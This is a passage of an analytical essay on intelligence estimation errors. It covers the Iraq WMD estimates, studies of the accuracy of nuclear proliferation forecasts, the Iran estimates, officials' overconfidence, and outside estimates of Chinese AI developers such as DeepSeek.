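The agencies' information about mobile biological laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had asked for asylum abroad and was talking to a foreign intelligence service. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 of his reports. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him, and the agency did not try to check who he was because it thought that was the analysts' job. His story made sense to the analysts because mobile laboratories would explain why inspectors had found nothing.

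The 2002 estimate cited multiple sources for the laboratories, but the other three had supplied one report each. One of these sources came from the Iraqi National Congress, a group of exiles who wanted to overthrow Saddam. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 without withdrawing his report, and by July analysts were using it again. Another source took back his story in 2003. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), all former senior intelligence officers, write in *Collection and Analysis on Iraq* that American spy reports often described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought they had more independent confirmation than they did.

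There were early signs that Curveball was unreliable. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In 2001 satellite photographs of a site he had described showed a wall across the path that he said the trucks used. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 a second foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

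That autumn a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. In December one of the chief's subordinates argued at a meeting that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. The agency's main analyst on Iraqi biological weapons replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them. The subordinate answered that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. The analyst prevailed, and on February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about the mobile laboratories. The division chief says he warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy before the speech, but they dispute his account.

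Technical detail was a poor test of Curveball's honesty, because a chemical engineer can describe a plausible laboratory whether or not it exists. Checks on his life story were more useful, but American investigators could not make them until after the invasion. His former supervisors told them he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret program had begun there. He had also said he was present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve people, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. It suspected he had lied to get permanent asylum.

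### How errors about one weapon spread to another

Curveball's stories also affected the estimate of chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting toward the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical program. Curveball's reports changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

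The claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons depended mainly on satellite photographs of trucks. From March 2002, analysts saw more and more tankers of a type that Iraq had used to move such weapons in the 1980s. They reasoned that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons, that so many shipments meant the army already had them, and that Iraq must therefore have made more within the past year. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being right, assuming the previous one was, the conclusion had about a 50 percent chance of being right. The estimate did not mention how much depended on the trucks.

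When analysts later re-examined photographs of one of the most suspicious sites, they concluded that the trucks were doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. Even the increase in traffic may not have been real. In March 2002 the United States began taking many more satellite photographs of suspected weapons sites, including ammunition depots that it had rarely photographed. Many of the analysts did not know this, so they may have thought traffic had increased because they were seeing more photographs of trucks.

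### When finding nothing counts as successful hiding

Denial and deception means hiding a program from outsiders and feeding them false signs about it. Iraq had been good at this before 1991, and analysts came to explain away almost any evidence against their views as denial and deception. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss their accounts as disinformation. The CIA acknowledged in a memo that UNSCOM, the UN commission that had run most of the inspections, had never found the mobile laboratories, but wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

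The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. In effect, they wanted proof that the program did not exist. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. Kerr and colleagues found the same problem in how the agencies collected information. The agencies directed their spies and satellites to fill in details about the weapons programs, but not to test whether the programs existed.

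A simple calculation shows how much a search that finds nothing should change an analyst's mind. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real odds in Iraq. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a country has a hidden program. Among 100 such countries, 80 would have a program and 20 would not. Suppose inspectors search them all.

If countries usually succeed in hiding their programs, inspectors might find only one program in five. They would find nothing in 64 of the 80 countries that have a program, and nothing in the 20 that don't. Of the 84 countries where they find nothing, 64, or 76 percent, have a program. The analyst's belief should therefore fall only slightly, from 80 percent to 76.

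If inspectors usually find what is there, they might find four programs in five. They would then find nothing in 16 of the countries with a program and in the 20 without one. Now only 16 of the 36 have a program, and the analyst's belief should fall to 44 percent. In general, if *p* is the original belief and *d* is the chance that a search finds a program that exists, the belief after a failed search is:

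*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

An analyst who thinks that hiding usually works can reasonably give little weight to one failed search. But a failed search should never make the analyst more confident that there is a program, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing when there is nothing to find. If each search has a one-in-five chance of finding an existing program and the searches are independent, ten failures should reduce the analyst's belief that there is a program from 80 percent to about 30 percent. Real searches aren't fully independent, since a trick that fools one team may fool the next, so the belief should fall more slowly.

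The 1991 surprise was also a poor guide to how often later inspectors would fail, and analysts should have expected them to find much more than their predecessors had. The inspectors who missed the calutrons before the Gulf War had checked only material that Iraq declared, but those who came after the war had much greater powers. Within two months they caught Iraq moving calutron parts, and in early 1995 they confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian industry could use.

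There were no inspections between late 1998 and late 2002, however, and Iraq could have started new programs in that time. It was reasonable for analysts to become somewhat less sure that Iraq was disarmed, but the lack of inspections didn't show that Iraq had started any.

### Why Iraq behaved as if it had something to hide

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had at first meant to keep some of his weapons. He expected the inspections to be short and ineffective. When they turned out to be intrusive, he ordered Hussein Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in July 1991. Iraq destroyed them secretly and without proper records, so it could not later prove that it had done so. Probably only a handful of senior officials knew about the decision.

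In 2006 the CIA wrote a 16-page study of how it had misread Iraq's reaction to the inspections. In passages that Time published, the study describes Kamil's defection as a turning point. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it decided to disclose more and cooperate better. But analysts saw the new disclosures as further proof that Iraq could hide things. The National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes the CIA's admission in the study that Iraq's statements had become mostly truthful by late 1995.

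Iraq nevertheless went on obstructing inspectors. The usual explanation is that Saddam was bluffing, because he wanted Iran and his other enemies to think he might still have the weapons. The survey group took this view, and some evidence supports it. Saddam did not tell his senior commanders until late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and they were surprised because he had boasted so much. In 2004 he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept the inspectors out.

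Some scholars argue that Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, and doubt that he was deliberately bluffing. In the late 1990s the inspectors were trying to find out how Iraq hid things from them, which led them to the security services that guarded him. He had good reason to be afraid, since the CIA had supported plots to overthrow him and American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. Iraq also kept saying publicly that it had disarmed, which would have undermined a bluff. Saddam's remark about Iran fits either explanation, because he could have wanted to hide his weakness without pretending to have any particular weapon.

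Saddam's fear for his safety seems to explain the obstruction better, while a bluff explains his boasting to his generals, and both could have been true. But if he would have kept inspectors away from his bodyguards whether or not he had weapons, the obstruction was weak evidence that he had them. The 2006 study similarly concluded that analysts had concentrated on the hunt for weapons and thought too little about what else "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect.

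Saddam misread the Americans too. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, he sent Washington several private offers to improve relations, which it rejected, and he could not believe that the United States would destroy his government. This was partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was, and he may have assumed that the Americans already knew he had disarmed.

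### Political pressure

Many people suspected that the Bush administration had pushed the agencies toward the answer it wanted. The analysts all told the commission that political pressure had not changed their judgments, and the commission found no evidence that it had. The CIA's ombudsman came to the same conclusion. But analysts may not recognize or admit that pressure affected them, so their denials don't settle the question.

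The commission's own account contains some evidence of subtler pressure. A Department of Energy analyst said his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Some analysts leaned toward the worst case because they expected American troops to face the weapons soon, but readers of the estimate weren't told this. CIA managers favored work that fit the consensus. After the invasion, two analysts who pressed for a reassessment had to leave the CIA's weapons center.

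The timing, however, suggests that pressure was not the main cause. Estimates of biological weapons began to rise in 2000, under President Clinton, when Curveball started talking. The CIA decided the tubes were for centrifuges in 2001, before the September 11 attacks made a war with Iraq much more likely. The chemical estimate jumped during the debate over the war, but by then analysts had the truck photographs. Kerr and colleagues also think that policymakers mostly deferred to the agencies on weapons, because secret technical evidence seemed to give the agencies special expertise. Policymakers paid little attention to the agencies' largely accurate warnings about Iraqi society after an invasion. The approaching war probably did more to discourage analysts from rethinking their judgments than to create them.

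### Reasonable but too certain

The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that it was reasonable to think Iraq had these weapons, but that the agencies were far too certain. In his view, better analysis would have made them less confident without leading them to the opposite conclusion. The commission largely agreed, and thought the original suspicion was sensible given that Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied about its programs and obstructed inspectors.

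Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. This is weaker support for Jervis than it seems, because the services shared reports without always revealing the sources, and several may have been relying on the same people. The beliefs of Iraq's own commanders are better support. Many apparently thought that Saddam was keeping some chemical weapons in reserve, even after he told them that there were none, so an American spy among them might have made the estimate worse.

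Jervis's argument is convincing for chemical and biological weapons but less so for the nuclear program. The tubes matched a rocket that Iraq had already declared, and the other evidence was weak. The State Department's intelligence bureau had access to the same debate and came much closer to the truth. Better analysis of the nuclear program should have changed the conclusion as well as the level of confidence.

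The agencies' confidence was too high even by their own account of the evidence. In the estimate, they expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons but admitted that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. On the thirteenth page, they wrote that they knew less about the nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War. The analysts based most of their confidence on Iraq's past behavior instead of the quality of their evidence. They could have written that Iraq probably still had some chemical and biological weapons, but that they had low confidence in this judgment because almost all their good evidence was at least four years old.

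## What studies since 2004 found about how often estimates err, and which way

American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002, so Iraq alone can't show which error is more common. Since 2004, several researchers have compared old estimates of nuclear programs with what historians now know, and their findings differ widely. One researcher found that most forecasts were far too high. Another found that well over 90 percent of American and British estimates were right, and that the rest were usually too low.

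### Forecasts of who would build the bomb

In 1957 US intelligence agencies began writing estimates of how many more countries would get nuclear weapons, usually within ten years. Jonas Schneider of ETH Zurich reviewed the twelve that the government had declassified by 2018, comparing the countries that analysts expected to pursue or acquire the bomb with those that did. His review is a chapter in Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty's *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (2020).

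Eight of the twelve estimates predicted far too many new nuclear powers, three predicted slightly too few, and in the remaining one the errors canceled out. None was right about every country. Analysts predicted too many in the 1950s, slightly too few in three of the five estimates from the 1960s, and too many again from the mid-1970s.

Some forecasts that a country would build a bomb may look wrong only because they led the United States to press that country to give up its program. Alarming forecasts did help bring about the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, but Schneider writes that his results stay the same when he allows for this effect.

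In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), Nicholas Miller divided the seven estimates from 1957 to 1966 into 253 judgments about what countries intended to do. He set aside 54 as too vague to score and turned the other 199 into probabilities. He counted a judgment as right if analysts gave better than even odds to something that happened, or worse than even odds to something that didn't. By this measure, close to 80 percent were right. The share rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960, and it averaged about 87 percent from 1960 to 1966.

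Analysts also became better at knowing when to be sure. In 1957 and 1958 they stated 14 judgments as certain, and only 6 turned out to be true. From 1960 to 1966 they stated 31 as certain, and 29 were true.

By a count based on the percentages in Miller's online appendix, analysts in 1957 and 1958 wrongly predicted 18 times that a country would seek nuclear weapons and 4 times that it wouldn't. From 1960 to 1966, they made 8 errors of the first kind and 13 of the second. Schneider found the same change, although he scored whole estimates instead of single judgments.

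The 199 judgments are weaker evidence than 199 independent judgments would be, because many of them repeat one another. West Germany and Japan account for 20 each. Once analysts had correctly decided that West Germany would not build a bomb, each later estimate that repeated the judgment could count as another correct one.

Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures. Their accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for countries they had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, and by 14 points for other countries, too little to rule out chance. Miller also checked other explanations. New spy satellites can't account for the improvement, because they photographed countries such as China and India, while the estimates improved most for American allies. The Kennedy administration cared more about nuclear proliferation than its predecessor, but that can't explain the improvement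 either, because accuracy had already risen before Kennedy took office. Nor can vaguer wording, since the share of vague judgments was slightly lower in the 1960s.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help forecasters outside government too. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports on experts who made forecasts in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

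### Estimates of particular programs

*Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, covers American intelligence estimates of 16 of the 25 states that researchers believe tried to develop nuclear weapons. The United States overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine article about Montgomery. Montgomery and Mount mainly blamed government policy for distorting the analysis. Their explanation resembles Latham's finding that hawkish presidents received higher estimates of Soviet weapons.

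One of Montgomery's examples shows how uncertain such scores can be. American analysts warned in 2002 that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. Montgomery thought the warning followed worsening relations between the two countries more closely than it followed the evidence, and in 2010 he considered it dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The plant doesn't prove that the warning was right about 2002, but it makes the case a poor example of an overestimate. Researchers have to score estimates of secret programs against the information available when they do the scoring, which itself includes estimates.

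Alex Bollfrass reached almost the opposite conclusion. He compared how well American, British, and East and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. The Americans did best and the British came second, both with well over 90 percent of estimates correct, while continental European services were wrong half the time. He reported in Good Authority that since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

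Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programs and for those that imported a lot of equipment. Iraq's program before 1991 fits both patterns. British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani buyer A. Q. Khan for years and still underestimated Pakistan's progress, although imports should make a program easier to follow. Estimates were more accurate where international inspectors checked a country's civilian nuclear plants strictly, even though the inspectors saw only what the country declared.

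A later case fits his view that underestimates are typical. In early 2017, the agencies told the new Trump administration that it had four years or more before North Korea could hit an American city with a nuclear missile, according to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides*. North Korea tested missiles with the necessary range that same year. But Bollfrass points out that the agencies' longer-range forecasts were about right, since they had warned for decades that North Korea would be able to reach the American mainland at around this time.

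### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it scored | Accuracy | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 12 American forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons, 1957–1991 | None right about every country | 8 strongly too high, 3 slightly too low |
| Miller | 199 American judgments of countries' nuclear intentions, 1957–1966 | Close to 80 percent right | Mostly too high in 1957–1958, more often too low from 1960 |
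| Montgomery and Mount | American estimates of 16 countries that sought the bomb | At most 7 of 16 right | 9 too high |
| Bollfrass | American, British and German estimates of nuclear programs during the Cold War | Well over 90 percent right for the United States and Britain | Since the 1960s, ten times as many too low as too high |

Schneider and Miller both scored a 1974 estimate. Schneider counts it among those that were too high, while Miller, who added it as a check on his main results, found 89 percent of its judgments right. Both can be correct. For example, if an estimate predicts that three of 18 countries will build a bomb, and only one of those three and none of the others do, the analysts were right about 16 countries, or 89 percent, but predicted three times too many new nuclear powers. Their estimate would have been a good guide to whether a particular country would build a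 bomb, but not to how many countries would.

The choice of countries matters for the same reason. Most countries never try to build a bomb, and an analyst can easily be right about many of them. Montgomery and Mount studied only countries that probably did try, so their sample leaves out most of the easy cases.

The studies also covered different kinds of judgments. Schneider and Miller mostly scored predictions of what governments would decide, while Bollfrass included many judgments about programs that already existed. This probably explains much of the difference in the direction of the errors they found. Analysts who forecast that a country will want the bomb will often overestimate, because most countries that could build one choose not to. When a program already exists, its government hides parts of it, and analysts who miss those parts will underestimate the program.

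This doesn't explain Montgomery and Mount's result, since they studied actual programs and still found mostly overestimates. Some of the gap between the studies may come from programs like Iraq's before 1991, which was larger than analysts thought but also in worse shape. That counts as an underestimate if scored by size, but may not if scored by progress. Even so, the gap between nine overestimates in sixteen countries and ten underestimates for every overestimate is large, and differences in method may not explain all of it.

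Vague wording adds to the confusion. Schneider counted a prediction only if analysts wrote that a country "will" build weapons, or that this was likely or probable. He ignored anything that "might" or "could" happen. This is fair to the analysts, but readers don't always notice the difference between "could" and "will". After India's first nuclear test in 1974, two government papers warned that it could set off a chain reaction of new nuclear powers. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger concluded that further spread was "probably inevitable". A study that leaves out such warnings will miss some of the alarm they caused.

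Researchers also have to decide what counts as getting the bomb. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts predicted that India would build nuclear weapons. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, within the ten years the estimate covered, but did not turn it into a weapon. Schneider counts the forecast as an error, but someone who cared mainly about whether India could set off a nuclear explosion would call it a good forecast.

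### When capability stands in for intention

Schneider argues that analysts who don't know what a government wants base their forecasts on what it could do, which makes the forecasts too high. They expect bombs from governments that could build them but don't want to. They also expect bombs too soon, because a list of plants and equipment doesn't show how hard it is to make everything work together.

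The first error is easy to make because so few capable countries finish a bomb. Schneider estimates that 40 to 50 countries have the industry and expertise to develop one. About 35 of them took some steps toward a weapon, and only ten ended up with an arsenal. An analyst who predicted a bomb in every capable country would be wrong about at least three quarters of them.

Analysts knew the danger, and every estimate in Schneider's sample discussed capabilities separately from what governments would probably do, but the agencies' own reviews found that this had not been enough. A review of the 1958 estimate criticized reports from abroad for containing too little about the politics of nuclear decisions. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council concluded that analysts had found the political factors extremely hard to specify, so they had relied on "straight-line projections" of when a country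 would have enough material for a bomb. The council thought this had given the spread of nuclear weapons "an air of technological inevitability".

The changes over time also fit Schneider's argument. After the 1958 review, the State Department asked its embassies for more reports on nuclear politics. Most of the countries were American allies, where officials had many people to ask. By 1960 analysts could report with confidence that West Germany and Sweden had no plans for nuclear weapons, although both were becoming more able to build them. In the 1970s the agencies worried more about developing countries, where they had fewer contacts, and their forecasts were again too high. In 1974 analysts admitted that they had "no reliable information" about Taiwan's nuclear plans but still wrote that it would probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s. In 1982 they judged that a plant in Argentina was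 useful in practice only for making nuclear explosives, which Argentina never tried to build.

Schneider can't prove that analysts reasoned this way, because the government has declassified the estimates but very little of the work behind them. He acknowledges that outsiders can only propose a theory and check whether it fits. Miller's results support his theory, since accuracy improved most for the countries the agencies had decided to watch more closely.

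Evidence about intentions can mislead analysts too, especially when a government lies. In 1964 the CIA told a presidential committee that Israel had probably decided not to build nuclear weapons. Israel later built them. Miller found that judgments about Israel became less accurate after 1958. The analysts would have judged Israel more accurately if they had paid more attention to what it could do.

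### New rules after Iraq

The investigations of the Iraq failure led the US agencies to adopt common standards for analysis. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the standards require analysts to assess the quality of their sources, state their uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions. Where appropriate, analysts must also consider other explanations and compare new judgments with earlier ones. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence created a senior post to check whether reports met the standards.

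These rules address faults in the 2002 estimate. Analysts who followed them would have had to admit how much the estimate depended on Curveball and to compare the aluminum tubes with Iraq's rockets.

Nobody knows how much the rules have improved accuracy, because the reviewers don't score estimates for it. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whom Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, called this a "massive institutional bet" that good procedure produces accurate estimates. Incentives may also discourage analysts from following the rules. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that managers with tight deadlines can tire of analysts who question basic assumptions, and that analysts may prefer to avoid the argument and finish more reports.

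### Iran, 2001 to 2007

The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran judged that the country had stopped its weapons program in 2003, which seemed to reflect the new caution. If fear of another false alarm had made the agencies miss a real program, this would be the estimate to check.

Gareth Porter, an investigative journalist, interviewed former officials to reconstruct how the agencies wrote their estimates of Iran. In 2001, regional experts, including Paul Pillar, a senior Middle East analyst, thought Iran wanted the ability to build a bomb but had put off deciding whether to build one. Technical specialists at the CIA's weapons center thought it had already decided to do so. Pillar recalled that their case was "a matter of inference, not direct evidence". The specialists' view prevailed that year and again in 2005, with the help of documents that supposedly came from an Iranian laptop.

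The 2007 estimate almost repeated the same conclusion. A June draft still stated that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Thomas Fingar, who ran analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, told Porter that earlier estimates "damn near came to be sacred texts" and that nobody went back to check them. The agencies then obtained new information, mostly intercepted conversations between Iranian military figures, suggesting that the program had stopped. The White House was openly skeptical, and the analysts spent several weeks considering whether Iran had planted the evidence. They finished the new version in late October.

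The estimate therefore changed because of new evidence, not caution. The June draft came after the Iraq investigations, and if those had made analysts reluctant to accuse a government of seeking the bomb, that reluctance should have appeared in the draft. The agencies did handle the new evidence better than they had in 2002. They checked whether it was a trick, but did not dismiss it just because it could have been one.

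The available evidence suggests that the judgment was mostly right. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003. It found that some work continued after that, but saw no credible sign of any after 2009. The continued work supports Fingar, who dissented in 2007 because he thought the agencies knew too little to say with high confidence that every part of the program had stopped. The IAEA's findings are harder to reconcile with the view of Porter, who believes that the laptop documents were forgeries and doubts that the intercepts showed a weapons program even in 2003.

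If the inspectors were right, the CIA's specialists were correct in 2001 that Iran had a weapons program, but by 2005 they were using nearly the same reasoning to describe a program that had largely stopped. Analysts who infer a program from a country's capabilities will probably be slow to notice when it ends, because the equipment and experts are still there.

The 2007 estimate could still falsely reassure readers. In a footnote, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium, which excluded the enrichment Iran had declared. That enrichment continued, so Iran could come closer to a bomb even while its weapons program, as the agencies defined it, was halted. Fingar had wanted the analysts to examine why Iran had stopped the program and what might lead it to start again, but they ran out of time.

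### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The agencies held the same basic judgment for many years. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that they still thought Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israeli officials argued that Iran had advanced toward one. Israel attacked Iran that June, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

By July 2026 American intelligence agencies had reached a more worrying view of Iran's leader. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agencies believed Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father as supreme leader, wanted a warhead small enough to fit on a long-range missile. According to the report, they also believed he did not share the reluctance of his father, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear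 weapons in the 1990s.

This estimate of what Mojtaba wants relied on public statements and conversations from before the war that began in February 2026, and officials warned that much of the intelligence was that old. He had never publicly called for a bomb. He was wounded on the first day of the war, and by July he had not appeared in public. A war in which Israel bombed his father's compound could easily have made him want a bomb more, but it could also have convinced him that trying to build one was too dangerous. Even if the agencies were right about his wishes, that would not show that he had ordered anyone to build a weapon.

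The evidence of capability was also ambiguous. Iran had moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground complex. A government planning to secretly enrich uranium for a bomb might do this, but some American officials thought Iran was trying to protect its equipment from American strikes, which it would have reason to do whether or not it wanted a bomb.

In November 2026 inspectors still could not visit the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in 2025. Newsroom America's *FDD Brief* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an International Atomic Energy Agency board meeting on November 19. President Trump had also said there were indications that Iran was exploring chemical and biological weapons. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the United States was following "the same fraudulent script" it had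 used before invading Iraq. The next day CBS News, in *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* (2026), reported that Israel wanted another joint attack and that it was unclear whether Trump would agree.

The comparison with Iraq is partly apt, because Iran, like Saddam, may have reasons to keep inspectors out that have nothing to do with a weapons program. But Iraq had no nuclear program in 2002, while Iran had thousands of centrifuges before the bombing, and nobody disputes that it moved some of them. Bollfrass's finding that inspections improve estimates suggests that judgments of Iran made without them will be less reliable, but doesn't show whether they will be too high or too low.

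### How sure officials are, and how sure they should be

Studies of declassified estimates depend on a few countries and on what governments choose to release. Jeffrey Friedman, who with Zeckhauser had earlier argued that the agencies should score their own accuracy, avoided this problem by testing officials directly. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four institutions in the United States, Canada and Europe. These officers and officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

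The officials were much too confident. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did no better when they used words instead of percentages, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. They were more overconfident about the future than about present facts.

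Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. An official who gives a statement a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. If such statements are true 57 percent of the time, the official's average score on them will be:

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.35

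An official who answered 50 percent to everything would score 0.25. The average official in the study scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

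The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were asked about was true. To test this, Friedman gave some officials a question and others its reverse. Half might estimate the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chances that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add to 100 percent. Across 280 questions, they added to 110 percent on average, and the total exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them.

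This tilt toward false positives could be consistent with Bollfrass's finding of mostly underestimates, because people can be too ready to believe an idea only if someone has put it to them. Friedman suggests that asking whether Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges may have made analysts in 2002 more likely to say yes. He recommends estimating the chances of several explanations together, such as centrifuges, rockets and anything else. Before 1991 hardly anyone was asking whether Iraq was building calutrons, so analysts had no such idea to believe too easily. The same habit could therefore lead analysts to overestimate the programs they suspect without helping them discover the ones they haven't thought of.

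The survey measures quick intuition, but an intelligence estimate takes weeks or months and involves many people. The choice of questions may also matter, because a survey with many surprising facts makes people look more overconfident. Formal estimates have sometimes done much better. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were too cautious. The American judgments from the 1960s that Miller scored were also far more accurate than the survey answers. Friedman considers it an open question whether group work usually reduces overconfidence or makes it worse.

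A short explanation reduced some of the overconfidence. Before a randomly chosen group of officials started, Friedman showed them a graph of earlier groups' results and explained that those groups had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. The officials spent an average of two minutes on this. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not seen the explanation (lower is better), and Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to greater caution. They still did slightly worse than if they had answered 50 percent to every question. Friedman could survey each official only once, so he couldn't tell whether the improvement would last.

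## Outside estimates of Chinese AI developers, 2022–2026

Since 2022, Western officials, analysts and investors have tried to judge how far Chinese companies have got with AI, and some of their estimates can now be checked. Many people underestimated what a Chinese company could do with a modest number of chips, and others later announced that China had caught up when its best models were still months behind.

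### What the export controls were meant to do

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Developers need these chips to train AI models and run them for users. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rules stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best chips to China.

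Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2022), had said that the government was rethinking its policy of trying to stay a couple of generations ahead in technology. In advanced chips, he said, the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk). *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the think tank CNAS, describes the aim as freezing China's production of advanced chips and its supercomputing.

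These were aims more than forecasts, so they are hard to judge for accuracy. The aims for chip factories came fairly close to being met. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was still stuck at the 7-nanometer process, the generation of technology used in a phone that Huawei launched in 2023. But outsiders who assumed that stalled chipmaking would also stall Chinese AI were surprised.

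### DeepSeek's training cost

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) says that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before its models wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks.

R1 was very good but not the best. It scores 139 on the research group Epoch AI's combined measure of many tests. In Epoch AI's list of leading models, OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores 137, and its o1, from December 2024, scores 143. R1 was therefore between one and four months behind.

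R1's cost caused more alarm than its score. In December 2024 DeepSeek had published a technical report on V3, the model it built R1 from. According to the report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Nvidia had made the H800 for China, with slower links between chips, to comply with the 2022 rules.

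The figure is believable. Epoch estimates that training V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Dividing by the chip-hours gives roughly 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, about a third of the H800's rated speed for standard 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often achieve.

However, $5.6 million was the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek stated in its report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. Many commentators nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with American companies' entire budgets, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was. DeepSeek had published both the figure and its caveat weeks before the stock market reacted.

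### How many chips DeepSeek had

Other people thought DeepSeek must be concealing its real resources. That January Alexandr Wang, head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but it counted the H100's whole family, including weaker models that Nvidia had sold to China legally.

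The estimate that the company had 50,000 chips and the figure of 2,048 for its final training run could both be true, though people often treated the first as a rebuttal of the second. The company could have used the other chips for experiments and customers.

Later disclosures settled some of this. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported using about 2,200 H800s to serve its models at the busiest time of day. In September 2025 it published a paper in *Nature* that put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, on 512 H800s, and it acknowledged using some older A100 chips for preparatory work. Neither disclosure gives how many chips the company has in total. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said its own review showed that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The high estimates may be right,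 but they are unconfirmed.

### Huawei's output in 2025

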